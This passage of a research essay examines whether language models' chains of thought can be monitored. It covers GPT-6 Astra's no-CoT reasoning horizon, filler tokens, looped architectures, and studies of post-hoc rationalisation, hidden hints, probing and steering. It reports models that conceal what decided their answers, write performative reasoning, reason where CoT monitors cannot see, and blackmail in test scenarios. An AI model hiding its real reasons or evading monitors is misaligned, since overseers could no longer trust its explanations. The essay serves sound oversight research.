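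Astra answered at least 98% of the questions correctly on ten benchmarks, which made its horizon hard to estimate. The fitted curve was so flat that it gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, the estimate was 9 minutes. This is probably too low because it leaves out Astra's best results.

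A reader objected that the imaginary failures contradict what the curve predicts. The team replied that the curve predicts nothing useful when a model solves nearly everything, and that Astra already does badly on some quite short puzzles. That is a reasonable defence of a lower estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on tasks that nobody has run. Adding just one imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks reduces the median from 7.2 to 1.6 hours. The team's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

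Tests restricted to mathematics give a similar result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, published its findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), with the full report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Without written working, Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). No model that the institute had tested before got beyond problems that take about 6 minutes. *Think Fast* had cited an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for Astra in September, which is also several times the previous best.

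A model with a horizon of 40 minutes fails, by definition, half of the tasks that take a person 40 minutes. On the curve that puts Astra's horizon at 19 minutes, the tasks it gets right 80% of the time take a person only about a minute and a half.

### Why repeating the question or adding filler helps

When models answer without CoT, they often do better if the prompt repeats the question or ends with meaningless "filler tokens", such as a list of numbers. *Think Fast* tested filler tokens on Astra by listing the numbers from 1 up to some limit below each question. On competition mathematics, Astra scored 77% without filler. Adding 10 numbers raised the score by 2 percentage points, 100 by 9.5 and 500 by 12.4, while 1,000 did no better than 500.

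The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the benefit must come from the computation at their positions. Each added token passes through all the layers and can attend to the whole question. The model can use the extra positions to work on different parts of the problem at the same time, or to try several approaches, and the last position can collect the results.

Repeating the question helps for a related reason. A model can't attend to later text, so it processes the first sentence of a long problem without access to what it has to find, which is stated at the end. In a second copy, every word comes after the complete question, so the model can use that information when it processes the figures in the first sentence.

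Neither trick lengthens the chain of consecutive steps, because the added tokens, unlike those the model writes itself, don't depend on what it has worked out so far. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial amount of filler. The filler does let the model use more of what TC⁰ allows.

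Astra's other results fit this reading, with one exception. On a task built on hash functions, which scramble an input through a fixed series of operations, 1,000 filler tokens raised its score only from 20% to 25%. On science questions the gains were at most about 4 points. The exception was a numerical test of strategic scheming, where as few as ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points. The team offers no explanation for the drop. So filler tokens don't always help a model, and can apparently distract it.

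A model that fails on a question alone may succeed when 500 filler numbers follow it, even though it still hasn't written any reasoning. Horizons measured without filler therefore probably understate how much a model can do in its activations, at least in mathematics.

### Pretraining and reused layers

Astra's horizon is several times as long as its predecessors', which raises the question of what changed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links no-CoT reasoning to the quality of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The result of that phase is called a base model, and researchers judge it by its perplexity. If the model gives the i-th token of a test text the probability pᵢ, then

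perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

for a text of N tokens. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity lead to better reasoning without CoT, and that some changes to the architecture improve it too.

Predicting text plausibly trains this ability, because much human writing gives a result without the working, as when a textbook prints the answer straight after the exercise. When the text contains no written steps, a model can predict the answer well only by doing the steps internally. Claude did this on a small scale when it added 36 to 1959 to predict a publication year in a reference list.

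draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that perplexity and no-CoT ability go together, and called on all leading developers to publish both figures. Correlations between models leave the cause somewhat open, because a model with lower perplexity usually also has more parameters and often more layers. But if the link holds up, no-CoT reasoning will improve as a by-product of ordinary progress in pretraining, whether or not anyone aims for it.

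*Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post in which the reporter Stephanie Palazzolo called the technique in The Information's story about Astra "recurrent depth". draganover says Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that reuses its layers. Running a stack of 40 layers three times gives 120 layers of sequential computation but requires storing weights for only 40.

A second loop could also give the model another chance to use a fact stored in an earlier layer, but the ordinary looped models in Zhang and Chen's two-hop experiments still failed.

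With a design like this, the phrase "single pass" is ambiguous, because the input runs through the layers several times but no token comes out between the loops. For questions about unwritten reasoning, it is more useful to count everything that happens between one token and the next as one forward pass, however often the layers run. Opaque serial depth already works this way, since each loop adds its full length to the path. If the number of loops is fixed, the depth has a fixed limit, though a higher one than the layer count suggests. If the model could keep looping for as long as a problem required, the architecture would set no limit, and a reader could infer very little about how much reasoning took place from knowing that it happened in one pass.

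Pachocki said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He was referring to the computation graph, which includes every repetition of a layer, so Astra could still use a modest amount of looping. His statement also suggests that extra depth explains only part of Astra's improvement, because depth has at most doubled since GPT-4, while in AISI's tests alone the horizon has grown about sevenfold over the best earlier model. Most of the gain probably comes from models learning to use their layers better, unless a small increase in depth has a very large effect.

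### What Astra still can't do in one pass

Some commercial models can now follow a short trail of boxes in a single forward pass. On a lookup task of this kind in the *Think Fast* benchmarks, with up to ten hops, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%. Other puzzles that look no harder to a person are still difficult for models. The table gives the scores without CoT and the time horizons that *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* calculated for each task.

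| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| Tower of London (moving balls between pegs) | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen (sudoku with arithmetic) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

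Scores and horizons don't rank the tasks in the same order, because some tasks are shorter than others and some are easier to guess. Even so, the same model has a horizon of 24 minutes in mathematics and 15 seconds in KenKen. A person solving a KenKen puzzle tries a number, finds a contradiction two cells later, and goes back to try another. Each attempt depends on the result of the last, and a forward pass can't go back. It could in principle check many possibilities in parallel, but their number grows quickly with the size of the grid. Open models had a similar difficulty in Detkov's experiments, where they had trouble finding a point exactly two steps away in a random network. Crosswords may be hard for a different reason, since a model receives words as tokens and has no direct access to their letters.

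At the other end of the scale, Astra's horizon was 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage in records of another AI system's actions. A person would presumably spend most of that time reading. A forward pass takes in the whole record at once, so the long horizon reflects the amount of material more than the length of the reasoning. The time a person needs for a task includes both reading and reasoning. Whether a model can solve a half-hour problem in one pass depends on how much of that half hour a person spends on steps that depend on earlier ones.

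The overall figure is 15 to 40 minutes, but on the 16 benchmarks where Astra's results varied enough for a separate estimate, the median horizon was only 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. That comparison excludes the tasks Astra has mastered, including some that GPT-5.5 failed about half the time. Screening a job application involves comparing a few facts that are all in the prompt. Hardly any step depends on the result of another, so a current model can easily do it before writing its first word.

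## What makes an explanation a post-hoc rationalisation

An explanation written after a decision is a post-hoc rationalisation only if it leaves out or misstates what led to the decision. A current model can decide the screening question before it writes a word. If it rejects the applicant because two years is less than five, and then writes exactly that, its explanation is not a rationalisation.

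Researchers often treat these two conditions as one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for any case in which the model determines its answer before the CoT, and calls that answer the pre-committed answer. This definition covers only when the model determines its answer, not whether the reasons it gives are true.

### How the text and the answer can be connected

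Small diagrams help here, with an arrow for "influences". In the simplest case, the question influences the answer only through the text:

question → CoT → answer

If a model follows a trail of 100 numbered boxes by writing down each number, changing one number halfway through the text would put it on a different trail, and it would probably end at a different box.

The CoT can also be a side branch:

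CoT ← question → answer

Suppose someone asks a model which language most people in Paris speak. It may write two sentences about France first, but it would answer "French" whatever those sentences were.

The third possibility is a mixture, in which the question influences the answer both through the text and directly:

question → CoT → answer, together with question → answer

In the screening example, the applicant's name might make "No" somewhat more likely regardless of what the model writes, while the remark about experience makes it even more likely.

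*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning by the simplest of these diagrams. The prompt must influence the answer through the CoT, and a direct path from prompt to answer makes the reasoning unfaithful. Researchers can test this on any task, without planting a hint or knowing the model's internal computations, by comparing how sensitive the answer is to the prompt tokens and to the CoT tokens. But the diagram shows only whether the CoT influenced the answer, and a CoT can describe a decision accurately without having influenced it.

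### An early answer with an accurate account

The blogger nostalgebraist made this point in 2024, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. The essay argues that the path from question to CoT to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a CoT to reflect how the model reached its answer. It isn't necessary because of cases like this:

CoT ← actual reasoning → answer

When a question is easy, a single forward pass may be enough to compute the answer. The answer and the CoT then both reflect information the model has already computed. In the screening case, the middle layers could compare the candidate's two years of experience with the required five, and that comparison could produce both the "No" and the sentence about experience. The sentence would then be true even though deleting it would not change the answer.

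Many experiments on faithfulness alter a CoT and check whether the answer changes. nostalgebraist compares this to an imaginary psychology study in which the experimenter asks which language people mostly speak in Paris, then switches on a machine that controls the subject's voice. The machine makes the subject say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and releases them just before the last word of their answer. If they say "French", they contradict what they have just said, and the experimenter judges them unfaithful. To pass, they have to say "Italian", which they know is false.

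*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* counts a model as unfaithful if it gives the right answer despite a mistake planted in its reasoning, while accepting that this may be what people want. Such a result shows that the model didn't need the written reasoning, but is little evidence of whether the reasoning the model would have written on its own was accurate. Larger models may also look less faithful on these tests simply because more of the questions are easy for them.

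The argument shows that a model that settles on its answer early can still explain it accurately, but not that it usually does. Training for correct answers discourages false steps in the CoT only when the answer depends on them, because otherwise a false step doesn't make the answer less accurate.

There is some evidence, from one small open model, that a CoT's influence on the answer is almost unrelated to its accuracy. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) scored CoTs from Gemma-2-2B on how well their concepts aligned with features inside the model and on how much they changed the probability of the answer. The correlation between a high score on one measure and a high score on the other was 0.04 for school science questions and 0.12 for mathematics word problems.

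### Reasons that matter and still mislead

A CoT can also lead to the answer and still hide what decided it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter would normally work out that the third side is 13 cm and add the three to get 30. If the prompt also contains the false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may copy this line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the total came from. The answer depends on that step, but a reader would think the model had added the numbers.

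Something similar could happen to the job applicant. The model might describe the same CV as showing "only two years of experience" under one name and "two years of highly relevant experience" under another. If the verdict then follows from the wording, all of the name's influence passes through the CoT, so the case fits the simplest diagram, but a reader of the CoT wouldn't see that the name was decisive. nostalgebraist describes a more extreme case, in which a model openly argues for an answer on one ground while encoding a different argument in its choice of words, and its later passes use the hidden argument.

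The table sorts four versions of the rejection by when the model settled on "No" and whether its paragraph is accurate.

| | The paragraph gives the real reason | The paragraph hides the real reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model decided before writing | It compared two years with five, then reported the comparison | It reacted to the name, then wrote about experience |
| Model decided while writing | It wrote "only two years" and rejected the applicant on that ground | The name led it to write "only two years", which led to the rejection |

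Only the version at the top right is a post-hoc rationalisation in the full sense. The one below it misleads the employer just as badly, but the model had not decided anything before it started writing.

The employer can't tell these versions apart by reading, because the paragraph could be the same in all four. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) used the same chains of thought to train an ordinary model and one that reasons post hoc. The post-hoc model's prompts included the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. One task was to find the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. The ordinary model used the working to find the number, while the post-hoc model used the same working to support a number it already had. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the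 general point that even a perfectly consistent chain doesn't reveal whether a model reasoned step by step or explained itself afterwards.

### Omission, error, concealment and gradual influence

Every explanation leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models mislead people, distinguishes among invented reasons, omissions such as skipped steps and unstated assumptions, and arguments that sound valid but stress the points in favour and play down those against.

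*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found both false reasons and omissions in CoTs from ordinary use, without planted hints. In one case, a model's CoT attributed its choice of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's popularity, which was not the real cause. In another, a model planned a historical timeline from a prompt that contradicted Woodrow Wilson's real-life neutrality. In 27 of 30 attempts, the CoT covered the geopolitics but not how the timeline would portray Wilson. Nobody could have predicted the portrayal from that reasoning, but the reasoning gave no false cause for it. An omission is rationalisation when the missing factor decided the outcome and the text offers other reasons instead.

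An honest error is also different from a rationalisation. The model might misread a date on the CV, conclude that the applicant has two years of experience instead of six, and reject them for it. The stated reason is wrong about the applicant, but it is the reason the model rejected them. The written reasoning can also misstate how a model reached a correct answer. For example, a model writes that the triangle's long side is 16 cm, then uses the correct 13 further down without comment. It must have done some of the work outside the text, but the slip doesn't disguise a motive. Barez and colleagues call such a CoT partially useful, since the answer is right even though the written reasoning is not.

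To conceal an influence deliberately, a model must represent it and leave it out of its explanation because of how a reader might respond. A model whose explanation doesn't match its computation may be rationalising without any such representation or motive, just as people can be unaware of what influenced them. nostalgebraist expects concealment mainly where training punishes a model for revealing its actual reasoning. Reading chains of thought cannot settle whether models can recognise what influences them.

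In some cases the model may reach its decision gradually as it writes. The applicant's name might make each judgement a little harsher, so that good qualifications become "adequate" and a gap in employment becomes "a concern". By the end "No" is the natural conclusion, though the model could have gone either way at the start. The paragraph would not be post hoc, because no decision came before it, but it would not be faithful either, since the same CV under a different name would have produced a different paragraph.

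### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

Much of the case that CoT is unfaithful comes from one kind of test. Researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its CoT doesn't mention the hint, they count the CoT as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, December 2025) objects that this confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A transformer weighs many things in parallel, and a readable explanation has to compress them into a single line of argument, which could explain why the CoT leaves out the hint.

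They first reproduced the usual result with three small open models. Besides the professor's hint, they used hints hidden in the prompt's metadata and black squares that marked the suggested option. By the standard test, at least 80% of the CoTs were unfaithful in every setting. They then ran other tests on the same CoTs. Replacing the whole CoT with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. Another test makes a model unlearn the content of a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the CoTs that the test could assess contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

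These results show that the text, or the knowledge in it, affected the answer, but the text may still omit part of the reason for that answer. A CoT in which the applicant's name led the model to write "only two years" would also pass the three-dots test.

A further experiment separates the direct path from the path through the text. Let x be the plain question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the CoT that the model writes for the plain question, cₕ the one it writes when it sees the hint, and p the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions,

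direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The hint's direct effect on the answer is measured by showing the model the hint but making it use the chain of thought (CoT) it wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint and inserting the CoT the model wrote with it. If that CoT had no effect on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

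With the professor hint, it differed clearly from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although none of the CoTs mentioned the professor. The stronger path depended on the hint: the metadata, which gave the answer away, mostly acted directly, while the black squares mostly acted through the text. Zaman and Srivastava also found traces of hint-related words in the activations where the model began a new reasoning step, as one would expect if the hint shaped the text as it was written. So a hint that the CoT doesn't mention often acts both directly and through the text, and in those cases it is wrong to call the CoT "purely post hoc".

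Their remaining argument uses repeated sampling. If a model leaves out the hint only to be brief, some of its CoTs should mention it when it answers the same question many times. Suppose n of its answers follow the hint and m of those come with a CoT that mentions it. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen CoTs does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n−m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 with 16 CoTs. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and for metadata and black squares the figure hardly rose at all.

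This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figure rises with k whenever the model mentions the hint at all. A model that mentions the hint in one CoT out of eight has an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen. The rise therefore can't distinguish a model that always takes the hint into account and usually leaves it out from one that is only occasionally candid. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the worry about cherry-picking and reply that random candour would have produced similar growth for every hint. But a model that almost never mentions metadata would also produce a flat line for that hint. The employer also reads only one paragraph about each applicant, so a mention in another sample wouldn't inform them.

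The measurements are also rough. The model that checked for mentions of the hint found only 31% of the mentions that people found. The team therefore repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on CoTs that contained no words from the hint, and the findings held. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

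Zaman and Srivastava's title is a reply to Barez and colleagues, who first published their paper in 2025. The revised version of November 2026 lists four requirements for a faithful explanation:

- Each step matters to the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the reasoning.
- The text discloses every critical cause.
- The steps are sound, though this one is less strict because a model may really have reasoned badly.

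Under this list, a CoT can give a simplified causal account and need not report every internal computation. But a CoT that omits a critical cause is unfaithful, and calling it incomplete doesn't excuse the omission.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues call some CoTs "lossy, not false", such as when a model takes a memorised shortcut but describes a sensible longer route. They call a CoT that rationalises a biased answer "actively misleading". Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all CoTs are faithful. The dispute is mostly about whether a CoT that doesn't mention a hint is lossy or misleading.

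Barez and colleagues have the better argument on that point. The test counts only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint usually determined the answer, and a reader who doesn't know about the hint can't predict what the model would have answered without it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the rest of the text may still have mattered. The paragraph about the applicant could be good evidence that experience affected the decision without showing whether the name did.

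The distinction matters in practice because people rely on these texts. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on CoT. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the CoT being a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35. They advise continuing to read CoTs for monitoring, but checking them by other means before treating them as explanations.

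### People who defended a choice they had not made

Researchers can rarely be sure what a model's true reason was, but a card trick made this possible with people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a hidden second card to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

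Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they said afterwards they had suspected. In the other trials, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Some named features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. These reasons can't have caused the choice, so they clearly meet both conditions for a post-hoc rationalisation. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as those of unswapped choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) repeated the experiment with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

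The experiment is a reason not to treat fluency and confidence as signs that an explanation is accurate, whether it comes from a person or a model. It doesn't show that people always invent their reasons. Some participants described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held wasn't smiling.

The comparison with models is imperfect because the participants explained themselves after choosing, when their words could no longer affect the choice. A model writes its CoT before its answer, so the CoT may still influence the answer. A model that answers first and then has to explain is a closer match, but it can usually still read its earlier words, while the participants had to rely on memory.

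Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people and models on nearly the same task. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies, and they failed to notice 91% of the times Wu swapped their choice for the other reply. Wu also told fifteen models, in a friendly tone, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this, but some seem to have caught the error only by comparing the claim with the reasons they had written. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false claims when its first response included reasons and 51.7% when it contained only the choice. Six models rarely accepted the false claims in either condition, perhaps because they reread the two replies.

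Models should also get less leeway to rationalise than people do. Barez and colleagues point out that professionals have to back up their reasons with documents and licences, that training can teach a model to keep its objectives out of the text it writes, and that researchers are allowed to examine the inside of a model in ways they are not allowed to examine a person.

### Real reasoning with a false description

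A model can reason internally and rationalise in the same answer. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, someone gave Claude a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the result came to 4. According to Barez and colleagues, it had worked backwards from 4 and written 0.8 because it needed that value to reach 4. Finding that value was a real inference with an intermediate step, but Claude presented it as an ordinary forward calculation. Claude also misdescribed a real computation when it explained how it had added 36 and 59, though in that case it had no hint to justify.

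The same could happen to the job applicant. The model might infer the applicant's age from the graduation year on their CV, and from their age that they would probably retire soon. It might reject them for that reason, then give the employer an explanation about experience. That explanation would leave out both steps of the real reasoning that took place in the pass.

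## Evidence that answers are settled before the reasoning is written

An employer who suspects that the model rejected the applicant before writing its paragraph could delete the paragraph and ask for the verdict again. If the answer is still "No", the model could have reached it without the paragraph. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this kind of test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model at Anthropic.

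### Cutting and corrupting the text

The team used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought (CoTs) for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They had the model answer from progressively longer portions of each CoT, starting with no text and adding one sentence at a time. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one CoT, the model had to calculate 24% of 30%. When the other model changed the 24% to 20%, the first model got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

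They summarised each test as the area over a curve that plots how often the model gives its original answer against how much of the CoT is left intact. The area is 0 if the answer never changes, and it grows as the model needs more of the text to reach its original answer.

| Questions | CoT cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
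| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The CoT changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three easiest science sets. A model can rely on its CoT without becoming much more accurate. On the logic problems, the CoT often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

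One of the paper's findings no longer holds for current models. Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the CoT with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and they took this as a sign that the model did no useful unwritten computation at the extra positions. But filler does improve GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics.

The main criticism of the cutting test is that a model can look unfaithful because it finds the questions easy. A weak model can also look as if it had decided in advance because it picks option A whatever the text contains. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) corrected for such preferences. The small models then looked much less unfaithful. The corrected score, which was supposed to measure faithfulness, closely followed accuracy, which statistically accounted for about three quarters of its variation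 (R² = 0.74).

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several automatic measures of unfaithfulness with human judgements of the same CoTs. It scored each measure by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful CoT ranks above a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Using only whether the answer was wrong gave 0.696, as good as or better than every purpose-built metric. Among wrong answers, where people had found most of the unfaithful CoTs, no metric was detectably better than chance. A language model asked to judge the CoTs did better, scoring 0.782 across all answers.

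Another problem with planting mistakes in a CoT is that the model would not have written them itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone. The team inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the model's CoT. Some sentences came from people or other CoTs, and the model produced the rest by rewriting a sentence repeatedly until a version had the desired meaning. Sentences from people or other CoTs changed the rate of blackmail very little, while the model's own sometimes eliminated it. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. A model that keeps its answer after someone corrupts its CoT may therefore be ignoring text that doesn't fit, so keeping the answer doesn't show that the model decided before it started writing.

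### Reading the answer before the first word

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso looked for the answer in the activations instead. They studied five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each model answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, with 500 questions of each kind for training a probe and 500 for testing it.

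The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, the last token before the model began to write. They then let it write its CoT and answer. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, and did the same for no. The difference between the averages is the probe's direction:

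w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question with activation x gets the score

s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

which is high if x points in the "yes" direction. Because the researchers shuffled which option letter stood for yes, the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. The AUC here is the chance that a question the model will answer with yes scores higher than one it will answer with no. The table gives the range across the five models, next to the average change in accuracy when the models could write a CoT.

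| Question | Average gain from CoT | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.993–0.998 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | +1.2 points | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | +9.7 points | 0.688–0.878 |

On the first two tasks, where CoT adds almost nothing, the probe predicts the model's answer nearly perfectly before the model has written a word. It does much worse on logical deduction, as one would expect if the model works out the answer while writing.

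However, the gain from CoT doesn't fully explain the probe scores. Sport and logic benefit about equally from CoT, yet the probes do better on sport. The best probe score on logic also comes from Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy on that task improved most with CoT, from 65% to 90%. Its final answers were mostly correct, so perhaps the probe could predict them from anything in the activations that correlates with the correct answer, including information the model had not yet used.

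A probe may detect a kind of question rather than a decision. Cox and his co-authors accept a version of this objection. When they translated the probe directions into words, they mostly found general concepts such as "impossible" rather than labels for the answer. On their reading, the model represents something in the statement as impossible but has no internal representation of "my answer is no". For a question about anachronisms, representing that impossibility is enough to determine the answer.

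They also repeated the older tests on their models. Replacing the CoT with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. A CoT that argued for the wrong answer had a much larger effect. On the anachronism questions, it changed over half of every model's answers, although the models barely needed a CoT for them. A model can thus have an answer ready and still change it when its context contains an argument against it, so an answer that changes when someone plants a mistake in the CoT may still have been in place before the original CoT began.

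### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the probe's direction can influence the answer, the researchers steered with it. At every token after the prompt, they changed the activation in one layer from xₜ to

xₜ + αw

with a positive α to push towards yes and a negative one to push towards no. As a comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. The probe's direction always changed more answers. Strong random pushes tended to change about half of them, which is what a model would produce on yes-or-no questions if it had been reduced to guessing.

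In one example, the researchers asked the model whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. Without steering, the model said no. When they steered it towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Other steered chains of thought contained only true statements but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. With stronger steering, more of the chains of thought combined false statements with a conclusion that wouldn't follow even if those statements were true.

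The Messi case does not establish that the model wrote a false fact to support an answer it had already settled on, because the steering continued while the model was writing. A model pushed towards "plausible" at every token may be more likely to write a sentence that makes the scene plausible, and the "yes" may then follow from that sentence in the ordinary way. Cox and his co-authors reply that in the other cases the answer changed even though the text stayed correct, so the influence must have bypassed the text. That is right, but the steering also acted on the answer's own tokens, so it could have changed the answer there directly. The researchers say that their method cannot separate these possibilities, and they take no position on whether steering edits an earlier commitment. Showing that the state at the colon fixes the answer would require changing the activations only up to the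 colon and checking whether the answer still flips.

In an additional test on one reasoning model, probes had some success at predicting the answer, but steering rarely changed it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got stronger results when they studied whether a reasoning model calls an external tool, such as a search engine, or answers on its own. A probe could predict this choice with high confidence before the CoT, in some cases before its first token. Steering changed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the CoT often justified the new choice.

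*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, presented at ICML 2026, identified a possible source of early answers. Models from three families stored an internal estimate of each option's correctness at the end of that option and at the punctuation mark after it, so a model had estimates for all four options by the time it had read option D. When the researchers changed these estimates to favour a particular option, the model invented a chain of thought to support it. This happened less on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

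### Recall and calculation

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answer through the CoT of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At each point they predicted the final answer both by probing the activations so far and by making the model answer immediately from its unfinished CoT. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same unfinished text and either named the answer the model had indicated or reported that it couldn't tell yet. When the probe and the forced answer are right long before the monitor, the model is writing as if it were undecided while its activations already point to an answer. The researchers call such a CoT performative.

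On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor's accuracy caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The team compared how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the CoT, where a difference of 0 means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a clear gap remained even on the hard questions.

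One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B over 90% as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the prompt. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, during which the probe's reading did not change.

Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The model's reasoning first pointed to the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Later reasoning can therefore still overturn an answer that the probe predicts with high confidence.

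Backtracking and sudden realisations of this kind were about half as frequent in CoTs where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045 in the others). This is some evidence that they aren't usually just for show. But a written change of mind came before the shift in the probe's reading in some settings and after it in others.

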